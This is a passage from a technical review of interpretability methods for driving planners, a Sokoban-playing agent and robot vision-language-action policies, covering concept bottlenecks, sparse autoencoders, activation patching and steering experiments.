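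Independent training is more effective because the layers after the bottleneck learn from correct concept labels, so they cannot learn to rely on quirks in the predicted scores. How much accuracy this loses depends on how complete the list of concepts is. Espinosa Zarlenga trained networks on the bird task with only 22 concepts. Independent training gave 47.6 per cent accuracy, while a network with 500 extra, unlabelled units beside the concepts reached 73.3 per cent.

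He concludes that some leakage is necessary, since a real list of concepts will nearly always omit something the task requires. In driving, for example, no list will cover every object or gesture that matters. He also disputes the common claim that leakage makes edits unreliable. Some leaky networks did ignore corrections to their concepts, but this changed when he added a loss that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their correct values.

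With this loss, the network with 500 extra units also used the named concepts much as a non-leaky one did. For each species, the two networks shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units. Two non-leaky networks trained from different starting weights shared 4.5, and a leaky network trained without the loss shared only 2.0 with the non-leaky one.

This is a good argument for using leaky networks when accuracy matters most and a partial explanation is better than none. The argument is less helpful after a crash. If a car with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units fails to brake, and every concept score is correct, the cause may lie in the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its decisions either. But with a strict bottleneck, investigators would at least know that the missing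 information never reached the final layers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) takes the stricter view that the more information leaks, the less a human overseer can follow the model's reasoning.

### Applying the method to camera images

A concept bottleneck does not require a symbolic scene. Koh and colleagues built theirs from the pixels of X-rays and photographs. Applying CW-Net's method to an end-to-end driving network would still require several changes.

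CW-Net's concept scores only have to rank paths that already exist, so they need not describe the exact curve of a bend. A network that outputs the points of a path directly would have to produce that curve from the concept scores alone, and a short list of concepts could hardly contain enough information. To give such a network a concept bottleneck, engineers would probably have to add a step that proposes candidate paths and ranks them. An earlier planner, in *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, already works this way. It takes raw lidar data and a detailed map, samples physically possible paths and picks the one with the lowest learned cost, so a concept layer could in principle replace its cost calculation.

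Engineers would also need concept labels for the images. A program can work out whether the car is close to a cyclist from the positions listed in a symbolic scene, but people would have to label camera frames by hand or use a separate perception system, whose mistakes would end up in the labels. The number of labels may be manageable, since *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an existing method that converts a trained network using only a small labelled subset of the data.

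Freezing the encoder could be a larger problem. In the bird experiment, linear probes on an ordinary trained network got 9.3 per cent of concept labels wrong, compared with 3.1 per cent for the jointly trained bottleneck. An encoder trained only to drive may similarly represent cyclists poorly, or in a form that a new classifier cannot easily use. Engineers could retrain the encoder with the concepts, but they would then be explaining a substantially different controller from the one they wanted to understand.

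Finally, they would need a replacement for the perception record that settled the cyclist test. They could run an independent detector on the same camera images. If it found the cyclist while the concept score stayed low, the cyclist was visible and the fault lay somewhere inside the controller. They would still have to look inside the encoder to find out whether it had lost the information about the cyclist or the concept classifier had failed to detect that information in the encoder's activations.

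## What is found when driving and game-playing networks are taken apart

Linear probes and concept layers can detect only what engineers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite the controller's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. People name the features afterwards. In 2026, two teams used SAEs to examine driving planners. Researchers have gone further with a much simpler controller, an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and found where it stores its plan.

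### From activations to named features

Let x be the d activations of one layer. An SAE with m features computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x)) and x̂ = W₂z

The matrix W₁ gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU removes any negative scores that remain. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in activation space, so x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its value in z. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many frames, often with an extra term that revives features that never become active. Engineers usually choose m larger than d to separate features that the layer stores in superposition.

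Suppose an SAE has learned the three overlapping directions in which the two-unit layer stored pedestrians, cones and trams, and that it keeps only one feature at a time. A pedestrian alone produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for the pedestrian and −0.5 for each of the others. The SAE keeps the pedestrian feature and rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. A pedestrian beside a tram produces (0.5, −0.87). The pedestrian and tram features each score 0.5, so the SAE drops one of them. When all three objects are present, the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an empty street, so no SAE can distinguish those two scenes.

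Nothing in this training refers to pedestrians or braking, so researchers have to work out what each feature responds to, usually by looking at the frames in which it is most active. If the top 50 all show a car close ahead, they might name the feature "car ahead". But those frames may also share a low speed or a particular street, so the name is a guess. Researchers can check it by editing the image or by making a heat map for that feature.

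Even a correct name does not show what the feature does to the output. Activation patching tests this. Researchers replace a feature's value in one frame with its value in another frame or its average over the data, leave the other features alone, and run the rest of the network. If f is an output and z̄ᵢ is the average of feature i, its effect is

average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ replaced by z̄ᵢ)|

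Suppose the feature "car ahead" has a value of 3 in one frame and 0.5 on average. If replacing 3 with 0.5 raises the path's safety score from 0.60 to 0.85, the feature lowered the score by 0.25 in that frame. Attribution patching, which takes less compute, multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two values. With a gradient of −0.08, the estimated reduction is 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.20. This method can estimate every feature's effect at once, but it fails where the gradient doesn't accurately predict the effect of larger changes, as in the heat-map examples.

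### A planner with one camera

Gagvani and colleagues built a small planner to examine in this way. It receives an image from a front camera, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The past motion and the instruction set the starting value of a query, a vector of 384 numbers. Four blocks of layers then update the query with information from the image. The planner uses the final query to generate 50 candidate paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error.

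Everything the planner uses to generate its paths passes through this query, so the team trained an SAE on it. The SAE had 384 features, no more than the query has dimensions, with at most 24 active at a time. If the query stores more than 384 things in superposition, the SAE cannot give each its own direction.

The team first grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups matched slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group identified the route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy. This shows the SAE found real structure, but the instruction was one of the numbers engineers had fed into the query, so finding it there was expected.

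It was less clear whether the features depended on the camera. Because planners can do well on recorded drives using little besides the car's own motion, the team ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of the three instructions and two past motions, one for a stopped car and one for a car at a steady 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

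| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Image | 14.3% |
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Instruction and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image and instruction in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and past motion in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

A feature that responds to a red light only when the car is moving would add to the combined share for image and past motion. Altogether, the image contributes to about a third of the variation, so the features do not just copy the other inputs. The shares depend on the inputs the team chose, and a wider range of speeds would probably have changed them. The shares also don't measure importance, because a feature that responds to a child running into the road may be active in one frame in 10,000 and add almost nothing to the total.

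### Turning the lights red

Gagvani and colleagues looked for features that respond to particular objects by editing the camera image and keeping the other inputs fixed. A vision-language model proposed a suitable edit for 615 of 1,000 scenes, and an image-editing model made it. The edits turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one scene, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop and caused large shifts in a small set of features.

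Some edits changed more than they should have. In one case, the editing model added a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. Any of these changes could have affected the features. In another case, a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path.

The team then increased the features that responded most to each edit, a method called steering. If a red light makes a feature more active and the feature helps to stop the car, increasing it should produce more braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other (0.172² ≈ 0.03).

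Gagvani and colleagues call this alignment moderate, but it is weak for diagnosis. An investigator who concluded that a feature made the car brake because it responded to a red light would be wrong nearly four times in ten. The planner may spread its response to a light over several features, so that changing one has a different effect from changing them together. The team also steered features in the scenes where those features were naturally most active, which may differ from the edited scenes.

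Some features had a reliable effect. Increasing feature 137 produced more braking in all 64 scenes where the team tested it. Yet it belongs to the group that is active in fast straight driving, so someone who named it after that group might have expected the opposite. The mismatch between when features are active and what they do was even clearer for sharp turns. Whether a feature was usually more active on sharply curved paths predicted the direction of its steering effect only 40.3 per cent of the time.

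A small added network that used the features to correct the scores of the planner's 50 candidate paths also reduced the average path error by 3.44 per cent, compared with 2.74 per cent for a network that used the raw activations. The SAE had therefore made some information easier to use, though this doesn't show that people had interpreted the features correctly.

The study's design limits what it shows about end-to-end controllers. The team used an existing, pretrained image-processing network and froze its weights, so training on driving data never changed those layers. They applied the SAE only to the query that drew on those layers. If a pedestrian were missing from the query, the SAE could not show whether the image layers had failed to detect her or the query had failed to collect the information. The tests were also entirely open-loop.

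### "Car ahead" and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard examined two planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the NAVSIM driving score, including collisions, progress, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard placed a sparse autoencoder (SAE) just before the scoring heads, where the network has a separate vector for each candidate path. An engineer can therefore compare the features behind a path the planner chose with those behind one it rejected.

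They also distinguished a feature's activity from its contribution to the score. At one junction, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight on. A list of active features would have suggested that the markings mattered, but not whether they counted for or against the path.

Several features were active when another vehicle was ahead, but they responded differently to its distance, type and colour. Patching showed that these "car ahead" features affected every scoring head. Their effect on the collision heads, which an engineer would hope to see, was much stronger for candidate paths likely to hit the vehicle. They also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that GTRS had learned a correlation, since a vehicle close ahead often means the car is approaching a junction or a red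 light.

This may be causal confusion, but it isn't necessarily a fault. If a lorry hides the light, a careful driver would also treat the lorry's stopping as a clue. Relying on the vehicle ahead would be dangerous when it runs a red light or when no vehicle is there. To see how much GTRS relies on each cue, engineers could change the light and the vehicle separately and compare the scores. Motzkus and Bernhard report no such test.

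Another reason the traffic-light head is hard to examine is that it gives its highest score when there is no violation. This includes every scene without a traffic light, so looking at the highest-scoring scenes reveals little. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest looking at the lowest-scoring scenes instead and training future heads to detect violations.

Their clearest finding is that the trained iPad planner effectively did not use its rear camera. Removing that camera's image did not change the features, and they found no measurable gradient from the output back to the camera. They suggest that the planner did not need the rear view to fit its training data, and that other planners trained on NAVSIM may have the same gap. This would matter when a car changes lanes in front of a faster one.

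### Better scores with three features switched off

When researchers insert an SAE into a planner, the later layers receive the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original x. Any information the SAE loses is lost to the planner as well. Motzkus and Bernhard measured the effect on GTRS with SAEs of several sizes. These are the results for the TopK type described above:

| Features in SAE | Active at once | Variation reproduced | Driving score |
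|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

Even a close reconstruction could change the driving. The SAE with 256 features reproduced the activations best but lowered the driving score, while one of the larger SAEs raised it. Motzkus and Bernhard still chose the SAE with 256 features because it represented the car's speed, acceleration and route command most clearly, and because they feared that a larger dictionary would memorise individual scenes. Like CW-Net's concepts, its features explain a planner slightly different from the original.

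They then set feature 177 and two features closely correlated with it to zero in every scene. Their analysis had shown that feature 177 had a negative influence on several scoring heads.

| Measure | With SAE | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
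| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new score was also well above the original planner's 0.524, and the change required no retraining. But the modified planner made less progress, so part of the gain may come from more cautious driving in general. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report a comparison in which three random features are switched off. That comparison matters because one of their unmodified SAEs had already raised the score to 0.552, so changing the activations can improve the result even when the change does not target a fault.

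They also don't say what feature 177 responds to. In the experiment, GTRS scored better without these features, but an engineer still would not know what the planner had been getting wrong, or in which scenes it might need the features.

### Finding a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. This need to think ahead makes Sokoban a common test of planning.

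In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next, and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board.

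The researchers guessed that a plan might include, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They trained linear probes to predict these answers from the network's 32 activations at that square alone. The probes did far better than similar ones given the visible board, so the network had computed something about its future moves.

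When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, these mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and sometimes changed when the first attempt hit an obstacle. The arrows predicted the agent's actions better if the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

To check that the agent used this plan, the team altered it. They built levels with a short route and a long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the direction leading into it. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in per cent, with random directions of similar size as a control:

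| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions varied widely in their results, but the probes' directions did better in every comparison. Bush and colleagues had found a plan that the agent used and that they could rewrite.

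### How the agent builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent with the same design and found they could read its future moves directly from its activations, without probes. The agent has 96 channels, each a grid of activations covering the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, high values mark future moves. For example, a "box right" channel is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

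The researchers tested these labels by erasing what a channel had stored from the previous step. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited single channels to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than using a probe (82.5 per cent). For the agent's own movements, editing channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and using a probe 20.7 per cent. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

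Because each channel had a meaning, the researchers could read the weights between channels as steps in a procedure. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. The agent must push the box right from columns 2, 3 and 4. The first layers activate the "box right" channel near the box and near the target. One set of weights extends the active squares right from the box, and another extends them left from the target, until they join.

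At a wall, the channel receives a negative value. The same weights carry this value back along the path, which weakens the blocked route and allows another to grow. Where two routes conflict at a square, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one dominates. To test the effect of walls, the researchers made these negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the plan then remained in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent for channels that store the next few moves.

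The researchers' account also predicts that the agent will take whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. In ordinary play, the shorter route usually connects first and the agent loses a little reward with every step, so an observer might conclude that it compares lengths. To test their prediction, the researchers started the agent with two partly drawn routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it took the shorter one.

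The agent, trained on 10 by 10 boards, could not solve a zigzag level on boards larger than 15 by 15 because the activations faded as the path grew. A 20 per cent increase in the weights that maintain the plan let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could leave the plan stuck on a wrong path.

### Why Sokoban was easier to read than a street

Both Sokoban teams could list what a plan might contain before they looked for one, because a box can only leave a square in one of four directions or stay there. Nobody has a complete list of what a driving plan may depend on, which could include a narrowing gap, a wet road or a driver's glance. SAEs are meant to work without such a list, but researchers then have to name the features, and the steering results show that a reasonable guess about a feature's effect can often be wrong.

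The network's layout also made it easier to interpret. Its activations form a grid that corresponds to the board, with small shifts, so the position of an active value shows which square it concerns. The planners that Gagvani's and Motzkus's teams examined compress a whole scene into one vector, in which a value's position doesn't correspond to a place in the scene.

The network Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only 96 channels, so they could inspect each one by hand. They still could not label 21 of the channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another. Sometimes moving the agent by one square changed its plan for no apparent reason.

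Even this small network contained a part whose internal state had no fixed axes, because its first two layers have no non-linear function between them. The researchers avoided this problem by multiplying together the weight matrices that lead from the picture of the board to the recurrent layers. The recurrent layers apply non-linear functions to each channel separately, which may have encouraged individual channels to take on a single meaning, as Elhage and colleagues would expect.

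Finally, the effect of an intervention is easier to judge in a puzzle than in driving. Researchers can build a level with exactly two routes, alter the agent's plan and see which route it takes. The test is closed-loop because the agent acts on the altered plan. In driving, a braking car may have many acceptable paths, and an edited street scene may contain unintended changes.

These results disprove the strongest version of the claim that end-to-end networks cannot be read. Training gave the Sokoban agent something close to an interface, though no engineer built one in. People can read its values, overwrite them and use them to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. Bush and colleagues report similar signs of planning in an agent with a different kind of network, and in a second small game. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan this way in an arbitrary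 environment.

Engineers can answer some questions about a whole input to a driving network, such as whether iPad uses its rear camera. They can also find connections worth testing, such as the one between a vehicle ahead and the traffic-light score. But neither driving study traced a failure to brake to its cause. To do that after a crash like the one in Tempe, investigators would need to find the features that respond to the pedestrian and show that restoring or increasing them makes the planner brake. If there were no such features, they would have to search the earlier layers, which neither team examined.

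In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same kinds of channels and the same way of extending paths in four more agents trained from different starting weights, and a simple program could label most of the channels. Neither driving study reports whether its features reappear in a retrained planner.

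## What altering activations reveals about robot policies

VLAs build on language models, and researchers have many methods for interpreting those, but the methods often rely on the output being text. To name a feature, researchers can calculate which words it makes more likely, or read the passages in which it is most active. To test the name, they can change the feature's value and read what the model writes next.

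Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain why features are harder to interpret in a robot policy. A vision-language-action (VLA) model might output a movement of 3 millimetres up and one degree of wrist rotation, and the same movement could be part of lifting a cup or clearing the rim of a bowl. Testing a feature also takes longer, because researchers have to let the robot finish the task, usually many times, to see whether it corrects a small deviation at the next step or the deviation grows until the hand misses the object. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, add that VLAs take several kinds of input and often combine a transformer with a separate method of generating actions.

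Words can still help identify directions inside the network, because the vision-language part learned them before it learned to move a robot. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compared internal directions in π0 and OpenVLA with the models' vocabulary and found some that matched words for speed or direction of movement. Altering these changed the robot's behaviour in simulation and on a real arm, without retraining. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that the effects included changes in speed and in how high the arm lifted. They also report that Jin's team could not steer a robot by meaning in this way.

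### Replaying one task in another task's scene

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's activations represent a task, such as "pick up the soup", or a movement to a particular place. They recorded the activations during a successful run of task A. They then gave the robot the scene and instruction for task B and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at every step. The arm should move toward task A's object in the new scene if the activations represented the task, or to where that object had been in the original scene if they represented a movement.

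The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers. The team replaced the outputs of the last two at all 50 positions that represent future actions. They repeated the experiment with four other VLAs, though the replaced layers varied. The full study, including other tests, used more than 420,000 runs.

To decide which task the arm was following, they compared its actions with those from ordinary runs of A and B. The cosine similarity of two actions is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For each step, the team calculated

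Δ = cos(action, action in A) − cos(action, action in B)

A positive Δ means the action was more like task A's. The main override rate excludes ties, which are steps where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are ties and Δ is above 0.05 in 38 of the other 40. The rate is then 95 per cent. If Δ is positive in 15 of the ties, including all the ties lowers the rate to 53 per cent.

| Model | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included | Success at task B |
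|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The figures for X-VLA and GR00T with ties included also use a different measure, the hand's velocity instead of the action. Only 5.6 per cent of GR00T's steps were ties, so its fall from 57.0 to 6.7 per cent must come mainly from the change of measure or the smaller set of runs. The evidence that these two models follow task A is therefore much weaker than it is for π0.5. All five models nearly always failed task B, but they could have failed it without doing task A.

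SmolVLA's lower rate is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the way SmolVLA's expert alternates between reading the vision-language part and processing its own actions. But they could not replace a layer's whole output in SmolVLA's code, so they replaced only what one component added to it. The rest of the live activations passed through, which might also explain why the recording had less influence.

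The team then tested π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained it on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, after which it succeeded in 76 per cent of runs. When they told it to put a soft toy in a bowl but injected activations from a block-stacking task, it reached for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and the other eight went wrong only after the gripper failed to hold the toy. The arm never did the other task without an injection, and did it in only one of 48 runs when they injected random activations of the same size.

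Finally, the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position. In the paper's abstract, the arm grasps once and then releases at the recorded position, while in the appendix, the gripper closes on empty air there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

### Does the replay show that the policy stores coordinates?

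Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", which send the arm to fixed places in the workspace regardless of what is there. The replay does not establish this for π0.5, because replacing the expert's last layer leaves the current scene almost no way to affect the action.

Like π0, π0.5 uses flow matching, and it computes the adjustments to its random starting numbers from the last layer's activations. If those activations come from task A, so do the adjustments. Suppose one number in the action started at −0.2 during task A, and the adjustments added 0.7, giving 0.5. If the same number starts at 0.1 during task B, the recorded adjustments give 0.8. In general,

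action = action in A + (random start in B − random start in A)

This formula does not depend on scene B. In simulation, the team confirmed that reusing task A's random start produced exactly the same action as in task A. They reused the start in every run on the physical arm, but not in the main simulated experiments.

The injection therefore works much like playing back recorded motor commands. Engineers could record a modular car's steering and braking on one street and play them back on another. The car would turn where the first street had turned, even if its planner normally followed the road perfectly. Similarly, even if π0.5 found the object by sight during task A, its last layer would contain only the movement needed to reach the object's position in that task.

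In one run of the physical test, without injected activations, the policy did reach the object in its new position. Grant and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed position is part of the injected program. That seems right, but the run also shows that the intact policy could adjust to an object's position on this task.

Several of the controls are equally consistent with playback. The override rate stayed at 54 out of 54 runs whether π0.5 was trained on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. If the method replays a policy's movements, the rate wouldn't depend on how the policy learned to choose them. Shuffling the recorded steps still gave a rate of 87 per cent in one test, so a high rate doesn't require a coherent movement. The random activations show that the content of the recording matters, but it would matter for any recorded command.

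Tests that leave the activations alone give better evidence for fixed positions. In LIBERO-PRO, researchers removed the salad dressing, and the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place. Grant and colleagues changed the object named in π0.5's instruction and found no statistically significant difference in where the hand finished. These results suggest that the policies rely heavily on familiar scenes, but they don't show whether a policy stores positions in the workspace, positions relative to other objects, or a link between a whole picture and a movement. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their injections don't distinguish between the first two possibilities either, and suggest shifting the entire simulated world to do so.

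### When the instruction matters

The team also ran the policies with an empty instruction. In LIBERO's Goal tasks, the same scene serves for ten different goals, so a picture does not show what to do. In its Object tasks, the objects vary, which gives the policy more to go on. These are the success rates:

| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, empty | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, empty |
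|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

The four models tested on both sets depended much more on the instruction when the scene left the goal open. Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed every Object task, but another version trained for the MetaWorld benchmark lost only three percentage points on its easy tasks and 21 on its hard ones. SmolVLA's training may therefore matter more than its architecture. In an earlier version of the study, based on three models and about 25,000 runs, Grant and colleagues had claimed that vision completely dominates. The newer results show that vision's dominance depends on the task.

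A robot policy can need an instruction without understanding it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs. Yet linear probes on the late layers of every model identified the type of instruction with more than 99 per cent accuracy. An engineer who relied on the probes alone would have overestimated how much the instruction controlled the robot.

### Restoring a goal without words

In a more informative experiment, Grant and colleagues altered the vision-language part early on and left the rest of the network free to respond to the cameras. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, so the policy no longer received its goal. They then calculated how the real instruction would have changed the activations at those positions and added that difference back. For π0.5, they averaged the difference into a single direction, while for the other models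 they added a separate vector at each position.

| Success at the chosen task | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler, goal added | 75% | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler, random change of same size | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

In four of the five models, the edit restored much or all of the lost performance. Because the arm still had to produce the movement itself, this tests whether later layers use the goal. Adding another task's direction did not help, so not just any instruction-like change is enough to restore performance.

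Each model represents the goal differently. Adding one direction at every position worked for π0.5 but failed in all 150 runs with SmolVLA, which needs a different change at each position. In X-VLA, the image-and-text encoder spreads the instruction into the image positions, so the edit had to cover those too. OpenVLA-OFT processes images and words in one shared stack of layers, and the edit had almost no effect. The layer also matters in π0.5, where edits at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language part restored the goal but early attempts at layers 9 and 13 failed.

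The team made each edit using runs in which the policy received the real instruction in the same scene. The edits therefore restored goals the policy could already carry out, and the team did not test whether an edit could override an instruction to do something else.

### Good reconstructions that stop the robot

Before researchers can use an SAE to alter a policy's features, they need to know whether the policy still works with the SAE in place. Jin and colleagues inserted SAEs into OpenVLA and π0.5 and measured success on LIBERO:

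| Where they inserted the SAE | Variance reproduced | Success without SAE | Success with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

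Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models output actions. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 possible values. Suppose its score is 5.02 for moving the hand forward and 5.00 for keeping it still. If the SAE lowers the first score by 0.03, the hand stays still. π0.5 outputs continuous numbers, so a similar error might only make the movement slightly shorter. In OpenVLA, a wrong token can also change the tokens after it. Many failed runs ended with the arm almost motionless, so each new picture was nearly the same as the last and the policy kept producing the same output.

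An SAE can also score well on reconstruction while making important errors. Suppose one activation has a variance of 1,000 for reasons unrelated to the task, while another controls the gripper and has a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduces only the first captures 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the gripper stops working. Something like this may have happened in OpenVLA's layer 16, where only 3.1 per cent of the SAE's features were ever active, though Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

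Grant and colleagues also found that SAEs reduced the original OpenVLA's success rate to zero at every layer except the last. OpenVLA-OFT uses the same underlying language model but outputs continuous numbers. It still succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average with SAEs, compared with 95 per cent without them. This difference supports the explanation based on tokens, although the two versions also differ in other ways.

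The problem can also occur with continuous actions. In another test, Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on the average of π0.5's 50 action positions. These SAEs reproduced more than 95 per cent of the variance in that average, but the robot's success rate fell from 90 to 3 per cent. SAEs that treated each position separately kept the rate at 81 per cent. The positions stand for successive moments, so if the gripper should be open for the first 25 and closed for the rest, the average describes neither state. For X-VLA, averaged SAEs did better than separate ones, with 80 per cent success against 51 per cent. Researchers therefore have to run the robot with each kind of SAE before trusting its features.

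Researchers can avoid much of the damage caused by replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction if they keep the original activations and add only the change they want. If raising a feature from 2 to 3 changes the reconstruction by some vector, they add that vector to the original activations. This preserves whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. In one comparison, this method raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with an averaged SAE from zero to 73 per cent.

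### Linking features to events in the movement

Jin and colleagues used this gentler method to test individual features. They could not name features from output words, so they looked for features that change during events in the robot's movement.

They first reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few points, usually four to seven per run, so that straight lines between them stayed close to the real path. They then grouped points from different runs of a task by the camera images, the arm's position, the gripper's state, and how far the task had progressed. They kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the runs. These mostly corresponded to recognisable events such as approaching, grasping, carrying or releasing an object.

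Next, they scored each feature on whether it rose, fell or briefly peaked at these events. For comparison, they also selected features that were highly active near events, features that were highly active throughout the task, and random features. They set the selected features to zero one at a time and let the robot continue. The table gives the change in success in percentage points, with a range where they tested several layers:

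| Features selected by | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision-language part | π0.5, action expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change at events | −19.2 | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Activity near events | −4.2 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Activity throughout task | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Random choice | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

In OpenVLA, when a feature was active predicted its importance better than how active it was. In π0.5's action expert, all three selection methods found features that the policy could not work without, so selecting by timing had no advantage. Even in OpenVLA, altering the features chosen for one task reduced success on other tasks nearly as much as on that task. These features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, so a feature active during a grasp does not necessarily represent grasping.

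Setting a feature to zero can also be too crude to show what the feature does. When Jin and colleagues strengthened one feature in π0.5's expert by half, the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 30 runs. With another feature, the arm lifted the bowl 7.2 centimetres higher and succeeded in all 20 runs. A test that recorded only success would have missed both effects. The first feature came from the random selection and had not been picked out by the ranking by events.

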